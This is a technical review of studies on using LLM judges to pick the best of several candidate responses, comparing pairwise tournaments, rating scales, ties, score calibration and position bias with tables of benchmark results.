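Part of the gain on AlpacaEval may reflect preferences that LLMs share, because the reference label comes from another LLM judge. Zhou and colleagues did rule out one such preference, for longer responses, since SFR-Judge 70B still raised Llama 3.1 8B from 25 to 37 percent on AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions, the average judge's picks were no better than the greedy response.

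In programming, harm is measured against the greedy response. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the code for BigCodeBench, its greedy response passed the tests 45.4 percent of the time and a random one 41.9 percent. The responses chosen by the nine pairwise judges passed between 40.0 and 43.6 percent of the time, so none of the judges beat the greedy response, though six beat the random pick. However, SFR-Judge 70B beat the greedy response on BigCodeBench with each of the other five generators.

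Zhou and colleagues also compared the size of each judge with the size of the generator. In mathematics, judges helped more the larger they were relative to the generator, and judges about a tenth of the generator's size made results worse on average. In instruction following, judges of every relative size helped. In programming, relative size made no difference.

### Pairs against ratings

Averaged over judges and generators, the round-robin beat both rating scales on every dataset except MBPP+, where all three formats did worse than the greedy response. The averages cover different sets of judges, because nine can compare responses and only six can rate them. But Zhou and colleagues found largely the same pattern among the five judges that can do both.

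SFR-Judge 70B is the best of those five. Its leaderboard result of 0.171 comes from the round-robin. Applying the leaderboard's formula to its published accuracies gives about 0.05 with the Likert scale and −0.01 with the additive scale. The next table shows the percentage of its picks from the ten responses by Llama 3.1 8B that were correct or, on AlpacaEval, that won.

| Dataset | Greedy | Likert | Additive | Round-robin | Oracle |
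|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 85.7 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| MATH | 24.7 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 |
| CHAMP | 29.3 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 63.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| MBPP+ | 54.5 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 76.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 31.7 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 27.3 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 40.5 | 55.1 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 87.8 |

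On GSM8k, the same judge choosing among the same responses achieves 75 percent of the oracle's gain with the round-robin, 25 percent with the Likert scale and 8 percent with the additive scale. Anyone who tested the judge only by its ratings would have greatly underestimated how well it can choose responses for this task.

Ties explain part of the gap. The judges were lenient and often gave many of the ten responses the same top score, and the most lenient judges gave it to all ten. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept every response with the top score and calculated the results for the worst, average and best tie-breaks. If three responses share the top score and two of them are correct, these results are 0, 2/3 and 1. Across the benchmark, the worst tie-breaks gave very poor results and the best came close to the oracle. The best responses were usually among those with the top score, but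 the judge had not separated them from the rest.

Fewer ties did not always lead to better picks. With the additive rubric, the two Prometheus judges gave the top score to fewer responses than the other judges did, but their average results were no better. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these judges relied on superficial features. If so, a finer scale separates the responses without ranking the better ones higher.

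This may also help to explain MBPP+. A round-robin turns small preferences into a ranking, even when they are mistaken. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the code for MBPP+, a random pick was correct 55.2 percent of the time. Prometheus 2 7B was correct 56.8 percent of the time with Likert ratings but only 47.6 percent with the round-robin. It evidently preferred something about the wrong programs, and this did less harm with ratings because ties left much of the choice to chance. On DeepSeek-Coder's responses, eight of the nine pairwise judges also did worse than a random pick. Mistaken preferences can't be the whole explanation, because SFR-Judge 70B beat the random pick in every format and still did better with ratings. But its four-point gap between the Likert scale and the round-robin is only about 15 of the 378 problems.

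### What changed along with the format

Skywork-Critic was trained on pairs and Themis on ratings, so their leaderboard ranks reflect training as well as format. Comparing the formats with a single judge is better, but the prompt still changes, and the round-robin uses nine times as many calls as rating does. Zhou and colleagues stress how much computation the round-robin takes, but they did not test whether averaging nine ratings per response would have matched it.

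They did test a change of prompt within the pairwise format, giving SFR-Judge 8B criteria that put correctness first for mathematics and programming. Its average fell on every dataset, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Fine-tuning had larger effects. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a pairwise judge, chose responses about as good as the greedy one. Fine-tuned judges of similar size did much better on instruction following and somewhat better on mathematics, but worse on programming.

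The reward models in JETTS help test whether reading one response at a time is the problem. Skywork's reward models and Skywork-Critic were trained on the same data, and both series include an 8B model built on Llama 3.1. The reward model outputs one number for each response, while the critic compares pairs. By the leaderboard's formula, the published accuracies give the 8B reward model about 0.09, compared with 0.039 for the 8B critic. OffsetBias also trained a reward model and a pairwise judge on one dataset, and the reward model gets about 0.05 and the judge −0.020. In both cases the reward model was the better selector, although it read each response once and the pairwise judge read each one 18 times.

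So pointwise scoring can work well when the scores are fine enough to separate the candidates. The rating formats seem to do poorly more because the judges write whole numbers from 1 to 5 than because they have no second response to compare. This evidence comes from only two pairs of models, though, and reward models differ from judges in more than their output. On AlpacaEval, the OffsetBias judge beat its reward model with all four generators, so comparing responses may still have an advantage where quality is a matter of taste.

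### The comparison with majority voting

Majority voting can also be used on GSM8k and MATH, and Zhou and colleagues found that no judge reliably beat it. On GSM8k, only SFR-Judge 70B and Skywork-Critic 70B improved on it substantially, and only with the weaker generators. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, majority voting was right 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for SFR-Judge 70B and 91.4 percent for Skywork-Critic 70B. The other seven pairwise judges were right less often than majority voting.

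On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B clearly beat majority voting, and again not with the strongest generators. With responses from Llama 3.1 70B, its round-robin used 90 judge calls per problem and picked a correct answer 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for majority voting.

The vote is hard for a pairwise judge to beat because it uses information the judge doesn't have. If six of ten solutions reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence for it, but a judge that sees two solutions at a time can't count the other eight. A judge's gain over the greedy response can therefore look large on a mathematics dataset even when the judge adds nothing to what the candidates already show.

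### Step checking against a knockout

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses majority voting as its baseline. Process reward models score each step of a solution. For comparison with their own process reward models, Zhang and colleagues had two ordinary LLMs from late 2024 choose among eight solutions. The LLMs were QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

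Each judge chose among the solutions in two ways. In the pairwise format, it ran a knockout tournament with seven comparisons. In the pointwise format, it marked each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and the solution with the highest share of correct steps won. The solutions came from the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

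| Generator | Judge | Step checking | Knockout | Majority vote | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.3 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| 72B | QwQ-32B-Preview | 68.9 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| 72B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 69.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 77.5 |

The knockout was better in three of the four cases. Extra calls probably don't explain this, since seven comparisons take about as many calls as checking eight solutions. The knockout did worse only when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged solutions by the 72B generator, and most of that loss came from two of the seven benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 76.0 to 71.4 percent on the science and technology questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and from 47.4 to 43.4 percent on Minerva Math. QwQ gained from the knockout with both generators, so the format seems to have suited it better.

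The MMLU questions also distort the comparison with majority voting. With the 72B generator, majority voting was right on 84.9 percent of them, and neither judge got above 76.0 percent in either format. On the other six benchmarks, QwQ's knockout averaged 69.7 percent and majority voting 67.8. The two methods nearly tie on the average over all seven because the knockout's large loss on MMLU offsets a useful gain on most of the other benchmarks.

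This experiment can't show that comparing is better than scoring in general, because the judge does a different task in each format. It picks the better solution in a knockout, but assesses how much of each solution is sound in step checking. A wrong solution whose only error is in the last of ten steps therefore gets 0.9, while a solution that reaches the correct answer after several faulty steps may get much less.

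Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct final answers by hand and found that a substantial share contained reasoning errors, especially on harder problems. A strict step checker would mark these solutions down, and the benchmark would penalise the checker for doing so because it counts only the final answer. The prompts may also differ in other ways. The paper includes the step-checking prompt used to label training data, which tells the judge to stop at the first error, but no pairwise prompt.

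Zhang and colleagues' 72B process reward model reached 69.3 percent with the 7B generator and 70.7 percent with the 72B generator, ahead of both LLM judges in either format. It scores one solution at a time, so here too a pointwise selector with fine-grained scores beat the pairwise judges.

### One trained judge in two tournaments

A third comparison keeps the judge and the pairwise prompt the same and changes only the bracket. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes judges at 7B and 32B that reason before choosing between two responses. Training used reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right response and −1 otherwise. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already proposed using a pairwise judge in a knockout for best-of-n selection in *Pairwise RM*, also known as *PairJudge RM*.

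The paper compares a knockout tournament with a round-robin that uses Elo ratings. The same 7B Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues used generated eight candidate solutions to each MATH problem. The judge voted either once or eight times on each pair. Accuracy is in percent.

| Format | 7B judge, one vote | 7B judge, eight votes | 32B judge, one vote | 32B judge, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
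| Knockout | 88.2 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Round-robin with Elo | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

The round-robin beat the knockout every time, but by no more than 0.3 points. For eight candidates, a round-robin takes 28 comparisons and a knockout takes seven, so the knockout is much more efficient. Changing from the 7B to the 32B judge made a difference of about 1.8 points, several times as much as changing the format.

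However, the 32B judge seems to have had little room to do better with any format. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, eight solutions by this generator had a Pass@8 of 92.0 percent on MATH, and majority voting got 87.1 percent, though the comparison is rough because the samples were different. The two tournaments could differ more on harder problems. The judge accepts only pairs, so the paper can't compare either tournament with pointwise scoring.

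A harder test used 32 candidates per question from MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, but only with the knockout. The 7B judge averaged 66.8 percent and the 32B judge 77.4 percent. A separate experiment measured the effect of reasoning by training judges on the same data and from the same base models to answer without reasoning first. On the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, the 7B judge was right 90.0 percent of the time with reasoning and 79.5 percent without it, and the 32B judge 98.3 and 90.9 percent.

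Repeated votes from these judges also give some evidence on whether errors repeat from vote to vote. Taking the majority of five votes raised the knockout's average from 66.8 to 68.2 percent with the 7B judge and from 77.4 to 79.7 percent with the 32B judge. On GPQA, it did not improve the 7B judge's result (49.2 percent with one vote and 49.0 percent with five).

The accuracies on single pairs suggest why. The 7B judge chose correctly on 57.9 percent of GPQA pairs with one vote and 58.3 percent with five. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, five votes would have raised its accuracy to about 65 percent. On MATH pairs, the 32B judge went from 94.3 percent with one vote to 95.4 percent with five, but under the same assumptions it would have exceeded 99 percent. Most of the errors were therefore on pairs that the judge tended to get wrong on every vote.

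## Audits that hold the judge fixed and change only the format

Tied scores hurt the rating formats in JETTS, but the round-robin also used nine times as many calls, so the benchmark couldn't isolate the effect of comparing responses. Landesberg tested this effect more directly by running scoring and comparison on the same responses. Comparison did far better than scoring in one test and worse in the other. Both tests build on a single benchmark, and how it was built helps explain why the results conflict.

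### The benchmark and its labels

The prompts are a sample of 5,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt comes with five responses. Two are from Llama 3.3 70B with the same system prompt, one is from that model with a different system prompt, one is from the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the last is a deliberately bad answer. In the main analysis, the judge chooses among the first four, because including a response that is easy to reject would make any judge look better. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, gives each response a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation.

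Every response also has a reference label between 0 and 1, which Landesberg took from an earlier dataset. GPT-5 produced these labels, also by scoring each response from 0 to 100 (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025, *Causal Judge Evaluation*). The benchmark therefore measures quality by another LLM's scores.

The judge picks the best of the four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for a random pick, and its recovery is only 21.0 percent. Yet across all responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which many teams would take as a sign that the judge is good enough to use.

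### Why the correlation looks better than the picks

Some prompts are harder than others, and on a hard prompt all four responses tend to be poor. A judge that notices this will give all four low scores, which raises its correlation with the labels but doesn't help it choose between them. To separate the two effects, Landesberg splits the judge's score S and the label O of response i to prompt x into a prompt average and a deviation from it:

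$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i} \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

Selection depends only on the deviations, and their correlation is 0.27. The global correlation mixes both parts. If B is the share of variance between prompts and W the share within them, then

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_O} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_S W_O}$$

Differences between prompts account for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the labels. The second term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. Only about an eighth of the global correlation of 0.47 comes from telling apart responses to the same prompt.

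If we replaced each score with the judge's average score for that prompt, all four responses would tie on every prompt and selection would be random. Yet by the same formula, the global correlation would be 0.48, slightly higher than before.

The gap between the global and within-prompt correlations should be smaller where prompts differ less. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with objective labels (correct or incorrect), where 70 percent of the label variance lies within prompts. The gap was smaller, with a global correlation of 0.38 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.30. Recovery was still only 30 percent, so selection can be weak even when the labels aren't written by an LLM.

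Landesberg also tried ordinary best-of-n selection, with all four candidates sampled from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2 percent. With only 24 prompts, the recovery figure could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

### Ties

The main judge could choose among 101 scores but used only about 20. It gave both responses the same score in 66.5 percent of the pairs, while the labels tied in 16.1 percent. At least two candidates shared the top score for 99 percent of the prompts in a sample of 500.

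When several responses share the top score, the pick among them is random. In the earlier pool with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a tie between all four gives a recovery of zero. If the judge ties only the best two, the pick averages 0.80 and recovery is 37 percent. If it ties the best three, recovery is 13 percent. In both of these cases, most of the possible gain is lost even though the judge put the best response in its top group and rejected at least one weaker response.

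Landesberg calls ties a major bottleneck, but two calculations in the same paper suggest that they are only part of the problem. The first assumes normally distributed qualities and scores without ties. Let ρ be the within-prompt correlation and Z independent noise, with both O and Z scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

$$S_i = \rho\, O_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z_i$$

The response with the highest score then has an expected quality of ρ times that of the best response, so recovery equals ρ. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, a judge without ties would recover 27 percent, only six points more than the actual 21.0 percent. This may understate how much ties reduce recovery, because Landesberg measured the correlation on the tied scores, and finer scores might correlate better.

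In the second calculation, Landesberg fixes the judge's noise and varies the number of possible scores. Recovery is 57.6 percent with continuous scores, 54.9 percent with 20 levels and 40.8 percent with five. A five-point scale like the one in JETTS would therefore lose much more than a 20-level scale. The greater problem is that judges use the levels unevenly. In 480 labelled responses from a public sample of the same dataset, Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found that 61 percent of the judge's scores were exactly 85. At that rate, ties at 85 alone would account for 37 percent of randomly chosen pairs.

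Landesberg also had five judges score the responses to about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Tied pairs | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The format is the same in every row, so these differences come from the judges. Four of the five judges tie 55 to 61 percent of pairs, yet their recovery ranges from 19 to 48 percent. GPT-5.2 has the fewest ties and the highest recovery. It may also have an advantage because the labels come from GPT-5, a closely related model.

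### Two tests of comparison

Landesberg's first format test used 7,000 pairs of responses, each pair written for the same prompt. The judge's preference was either derived from separate scores for the two responses or obtained by asking which response was better. The pairwise prompt allowed a tie only if the responses were truly indistinguishable, and it also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Separate scores produced ties in 59.8 percent of pairs, and pairwise comparison reduced this to 3.9 percent. Counting a tie as half right, accuracy was 60.5 percent with scores and 80.6 percent with comparison.

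The second test used pools of four responses. The judge either scored them or compared all six pairs in a round-robin. Landesberg ran it with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and with GPT-5 on 40. The table gives the recovery for both tests.

| Test | Judge named | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 matched pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Round-robin of four, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
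| Round-robin of four, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the judge and the setting. That may be true, but several more specific explanations are worth checking first.

#### Easy pairs

The 7,000 pairs include 500 controls, in which one response is the deliberately bad one. These pairs raise the recovery of both methods. If both methods got all 500 right, removing them would leave recovery at about 15 percent for scores and 58 percent for comparisons. The gap would be slightly wider, so the controls don't explain it.

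#### Close pairs

GPT-5's comparisons were right 66.3 percent of the time when the labels were close and 94.1 percent when they were far apart, so a pool of four similar responses could be harder than the average matched pair. As shown earlier, a round-robin of four finds a single better response with probability p<sup>2</sup>. If the other three responses are equally good, recovery is (p<sup>2</sup> − 0.25)/0.75, which is 53 percent for p = 0.806 and 25 percent for p = 0.663.

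So close pairs could have substantially lowered the result for comparisons. But GPT-5's comparisons did better in the round-robin (68.6 percent) than in the matched pairs (61.2 percent). GPT-4.1-mini's 12.3 percent corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 58 percent, which may well be low because of close pairs. Landesberg reports no matched-pair result for that judge, so we can't tell whether it would have done better on easier pairs.

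#### Prompt wording

The scoring prompt asks about helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but the pairwise prompt from the first test replaces accuracy with relevance. The first test therefore changed the criteria as well as the format. A judge might penalize factual errors less when comparing, which should have hurt comparison, yet comparison did well in that test. The round-robin used only six calls per prompt, so the judge saw each pair in one order and nothing offset any position bias.

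#### Small samples

Landesberg gives no error bars for the round-robin. In the main study, the 95 percent confidence interval for recovery is about ±2.2 points with 5,000 prompts. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so similar data would give roughly ±16 points with 100 prompts and ±25 with 40. GPT-4.1-mini's pointwise recovery was unstable, at 43.6 percent in the five-judge comparison and 26.2 percent here, a larger difference than the one between the two formats.

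The difference in quality was also small. Landesberg reports the gain over a random pick per thousand tokens, and multiplying by the token totals gives the overall gain. For GPT-5, scoring gained a total of about 2.35 over the 40 prompts and comparison gained about 2.02, with each response worth between 0 and 1. A single prompt could account for that difference, if scoring picked a response worth 0.83 and comparison picked one worth 0.5. For GPT-4.1-mini, the difference was about 1.1 over 100 prompts, so a few prompts could have produced it.

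Small samples can therefore explain why scoring came out ahead in the second test, but not why GPT-5's pointwise recovery rose from 21 percent to almost 80 percent. That increase is more than twice the margin of error for 40 prompts, and the comparison results changed much less.

#### A possible change of judge

The dataset's documentation suggests another explanation. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 to provide the labels and GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge that scored all the responses. They ran the judge at temperature 0 and GPT-5 at temperature 1, because GPT-5 didn't support temperature 0. Landesberg, however, says the judge was that same version of GPT-5, run at temperature 0.

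If the scores in the main study are really those of GPT-4.1-nano, the odd results make more sense. The public sample that Sood examined contains scores by GPT-4.1-nano, and they bunch in much the same way. Landesberg also tested GPT-4.1-nano separately, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, and found a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as for the main judge. (Its recovery was only 2 percent, though, so the match is incomplete.)

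In that case, the matched-pair test may have replaced GPT-4.1-nano's scores with GPT-5's comparisons. That would have changed the judge as well as the format, and the new judge would be the model that wrote the labels, so the 40-point gain could not be credited to comparison. If GPT-5 did give the scores, then it agreed poorly with its own labels on 5,000 prompts but very well on 40, which is hard to explain. It is unclear from the two papers which model gave the scores, and until someone reruns them, the matched-pair result is weak evidence about the format.

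The round-robin is better in this respect, because Landesberg reports token totals for both formats with each judge, which suggests new runs of both. However, if its reference is the stored labels, it is biased toward scoring, because GPT-5's picks are checked against separate scores by GPT-5, and scoring a response again reproduces such a label more directly than comparing it with another response. This bias could explain some of scoring's 11-point lead in the GPT-5 run. It should matter less for GPT-4.1-mini, but that run is noisy.

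### The token-matched arm

The round-robin took more calls than scoring, and its calls were longer. With GPT-4.1-mini, it used 478,549 tokens, compared with 199,087 for scoring. With GPT-5, the totals were 370,950 and 180,389. Landesberg therefore added a simulation with only four comparisons per prompt and described it as using the same number of tokens as four scores. Recovery in the simulation was 14.5 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2 percent for GPT-5, both still below scoring.

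This arm matches scoring in number of calls but not in tokens. Four of the six comparisons use about 319,000 tokens with GPT-4.1-mini, 60 percent more than scoring, and about 247,000 with GPT-5, 37 percent more. The tokens used for scoring would cover only about 2.5 comparisons per prompt with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.9 with GPT-5, slightly fewer than the three that a knockout among four responses needs.

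The error favours comparison, so it doesn't undermine the result that scoring was ahead. But the simulation is another sign of noise, because both judges had higher recovery with four comparisons than with six, by 2.2 and 4.6 points, when fewer comparisons should normally make the pick less accurate.

### The incomplete round-robins

One result for pools of four does favour pairwise comparison. Landesberg used Borda counting, which ranks candidates by how many comparisons they win, on 3,741 prompts that had some pairwise data. Compared with scores on the same prompts, Borda counting raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent and top-1 accuracy from 31.8 to 40.8 percent.

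The paper lists this method at six calls per prompt, but all six comparisons existed for only one prompt in 5,000. Landesberg therefore calls the result exploratory. If the comparisons came from the matched-pair test without its 500 controls, there were on average 1.7 per prompt.

If the qualities of four candidates are normally distributed, a perfect judge that compares just two of them, chosen at random, and keeps the better one has an expected recovery of 55 percent. A recovery of about 50 percent from so few comparisons is therefore not very surprising. The Borda result mostly repeats the finding that the verdicts on single pairs were fairly accurate. It can't show how a complete round-robin would do, and the doubt about which model gave the scores applies here too.

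### Getting finer scores from the same judge

Recalibrating the scores alone doesn't help an operator who wants to break ties without switching to comparisons. Landesberg fitted isotonic regression, which maps scores to labels by a curve that never falls, for all five judges. The global correlation rose by an average of 23 percent, but recovery fell by only 0.3 points. Such a curve can't reverse the order of two scores or separate equal ones. Adding response length to the calibration broke many ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but length was a poor guide to quality, and the judges' agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points.

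#### Repeated scores

Scoring each response several times and averaging the results is a more promising method. It requires a sampling temperature above zero. With five scores per response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tied top score fell from 99 to 29 percent. Accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent, a gain of 15 prompts. (Landesberg doesn't explain why the starting accuracy is so much higher than the 31.6 percent of the main study.)

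So averaging repeated scores removed most of the ties without improving the picks much. In JETTS, too, fewer ties didn't always mean better picks. But in the matched-pair test, comparison was right on 78.5 percent of the pairs that scores had tied. Either comparing brings out distinctions that even repeated scores miss, or, as suspected, a stronger judge did the comparing.

Scoring each of four candidates five times takes 20 calls. Landesberg also simulated an adaptive version that uses fewer calls. The judge scores each candidate once, and the process stops if the leader is at least 10 points ahead on the 100-point scale. Otherwise the judge rescores the top two until the gap reaches 10 points or each has three scores. This version averaged 7.7 calls per prompt and reached 51.0 percent accuracy. It kept 87 percent of the gain from full resampling with 23 percent of the extra calls.

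The saving in calls is clear, but the 87 percent is a ratio of two small gains, 2.6 and 3.0 points. Also, if three or four candidates share the top score, rescoring only two of them may leave out the best one.

#### Passing uncertain prompts to a better selector

A judge's pick is more likely to be far from the best when its five scores for a response vary widely. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.26 between this spread and the quality that a perfect selector would add. The gap between the top two scores did not help predict this, because it was almost always zero. Asking the judge for a 95 percent confidence interval with each score worked as well as scoring each response repeatedly, even though the intervals contained the true value only 74 percent of the time.

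An operator could use either the interval width or the score gap to decide which prompts to send to a more expensive judge. When a perfect selector was available for a quarter of the prompts, choosing those prompts by interval width achieved 26 percent of the maximum possible gain over choosing them at random, compared with 5 percent for the score gap.

#### The mean of the score distribution

Taking the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of the score it writes, as Kwok and colleagues do, can also break ties. Averaging many sampled scores would approach the same mean, but this method computes it from one call, provided that the operator can read the model's probabilities.

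The method works less well if the judge reasons first, because the judge then usually puts nearly all the probability on one score, and the mean is close to that score. Leaving out the reasoning spreads the distribution, so the mean can differ more from the most likely score. This doesn't necessarily make the judge worse. On 300 prompts, Landesberg found that the judge was 39 percent accurate when it wrote only a score, using six tokens per response, and 35 percent accurate when it reasoned step by step, using 287. The difference is about 12 prompts, so it is better evidence that reasoning didn't help than that it reduced accuracy.

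Token probabilities can also be badly overconfident. Landesberg compared three ways of measuring confidence on 490 pairs. When the judge's token probabilities gave response A an average 98 percent chance of being better, A was better only 61 percent of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability in words gave an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. These results are for pairwise verdicts, but if a score distribution were too narrow, its mean would add little to the most likely score. Like repeated scores, the mean reduces only random error.

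#### Scores as signs of preference

Sood proposes ignoring the size of score differences and using only their sign. In the public sample, the correlation between scores and labels is 0.39. But among all pairs of the 480 labelled responses with different scores, the response with the higher score also has the higher label 73.6 percent of the time. Sood concludes that the judge is better at ordering responses than at measuring them.

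However, the 480 responses come from one model configuration and answer different prompts. The 73.6 percent therefore includes the judge's ability to recognise hard prompts, which inflates the global correlation. Sood also looked at 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge tied 23 and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6 percent. But 18 of those 22 correct judgments were on pairs with a deliberately bad response. On the 29 pairs of ordinary responses, the judge tied 21 and was right on four of the other eight.

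Sood aims to estimate how often one model beats another over many prompts, and signs may be useful for that. They can't improve best-of-n selection, because a response with the top score beats every lower-scoring response and ties with any that share its score. A round-robin on the signs therefore returns the same top group.

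## Tests of the judge's consistency: presentation order and preference cycles

The studies so far compared a judge's picks with reference labels. Researchers can also test a judge's consistency, which requires no labels. The judge should pick the same response when two responses swap positions in the prompt, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. A judge that fails either test has made a mistake somewhere, unless the responses are equally good. A judge can still pass both tests if it makes the same mistake every time.

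### How often a swap changes the verdict

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduce SAGE, a benchmark that measures only consistency. In a first check on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order of the answers changed Llama 3 8B's verdict on 76.2 percent of the pairs, Qwen3 4B's on 44.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's on 25.3 percent. The judges could also call a tie, and a tie in one order with a winner in the other counts as a change. A judge that ignored position and chose among the three verdicts at random would change its verdict on two thirds of the pairs. Llama 3 8B changed its verdict more often than that, so it must have been choosing by position on many pairs.

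The full benchmark has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set, which resembles best-of-n selection. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, for six of the thirteen judges.

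| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |

All thirteen judges were much less consistent on the hard set. Some of the changes are random, because the judges ran at their default temperatures and could have changed a verdict even without a swap. The two Gemini judges may also have had an advantage in judging answers by a Gemini model. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with answers by Qwen3 235B and got almost the same rate (38.6 percent, compared with 38.8), but they apparently used only Qwen3 4B as the judge.

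When a program runs both orders and the verdict changes, the result is effectively a tie, and JETTS gives each response half a point. On the hard set, comparing in both orders therefore left between 25 and 57 percent of pairs undecided. Landesberg's pairwise test had a tie rate of 3.9 percent, but that figure counts only ties the judge declared. The comparison is rough because the data and most of the judges differ, but it suggests that pairwise judges are worse at separating similar responses than their declared tie rate indicates.

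Newer judges aren't always more consistent. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare news summaries in both orders at temperature 0. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 329 comparisons for GPT-4o mini, 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently out of 1,000 for each judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. If a sequential scan used this judge on similar pairs and always put the next candidate second, it would return the last response in the list about four times in five, regardless of quality.

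*BayesJudge* corrects for this by estimating one number per judge for its preference between positions. This works only if the preference is stable, and it may not be. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) gave six judges two tasks, deciding which of two school texts is easier to read and comparing student essays. Among the pairs on which GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict, it had favoured the first text in 97 percent on the reading task but only 3 percent on the essays. For the smaller of two Ministral judges, the figures were 89 and 2 percent. A correction fitted to one of these tasks would have made the bias worse on the other.

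### What a second call buys

Suppose a judge picks the better of two responses 90 percent of the time when that response comes first and 60 percent of the time when it comes second. If the program calls the judge once and chooses the order at random, the judge is right with probability (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75.

The program could instead run both orders and toss a coin when the verdicts disagree. Both verdicts are right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. They disagree in the remaining 42 percent of cases, and the coin toss gives the right answer in half of those. The overall accuracy is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75, the same as before, but with twice as many judge calls. A second vote therefore doesn't improve accuracy in a knockout match, just as it didn't for a judge without position bias.

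A third call does help if it settles the disagreements. A call in random order is right 75 percent of the time, so the match is right with probability 0.54 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 0.855, using 2.4 calls on average. Over the four rounds of a knockout with 16 candidates, this raises the chance that a single correct response survives from 0.32 to 0.53. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a judge at temperature 0 usually repeats its earlier verdict for the same order. A third call in random order then mostly picks one of the two conflicting verdicts at random.

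In a round-robin, the second call is useful even without a third. The correct response averages 0.75 points per match with one call or two, but the half points make its total vary less. Over 15 matches, the standard deviation of the total falls from 1.68 points with one call per match to 1.11 with both orders. Two calls in independently chosen random orders would give 1.19, so most of the improvement comes from the second verdict and only a little from balancing the order.

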